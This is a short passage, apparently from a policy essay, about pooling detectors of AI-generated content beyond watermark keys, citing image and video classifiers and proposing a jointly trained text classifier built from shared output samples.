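To cover open models, a pool would need a classifier as well as keys. Some companies already offer detectors that don't depend on a watermark. Google is testing one for images from its own and other companies' models, according to Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images*, and Nvidia has one for video, which gave the EBU mixed results. Developers could jointly train a text classifier by contributing samples of their models' output. This would resemble the exchange of malware samples more closely than any arrangement for keys would, because the classifier would need new samples whenever a new model came out.
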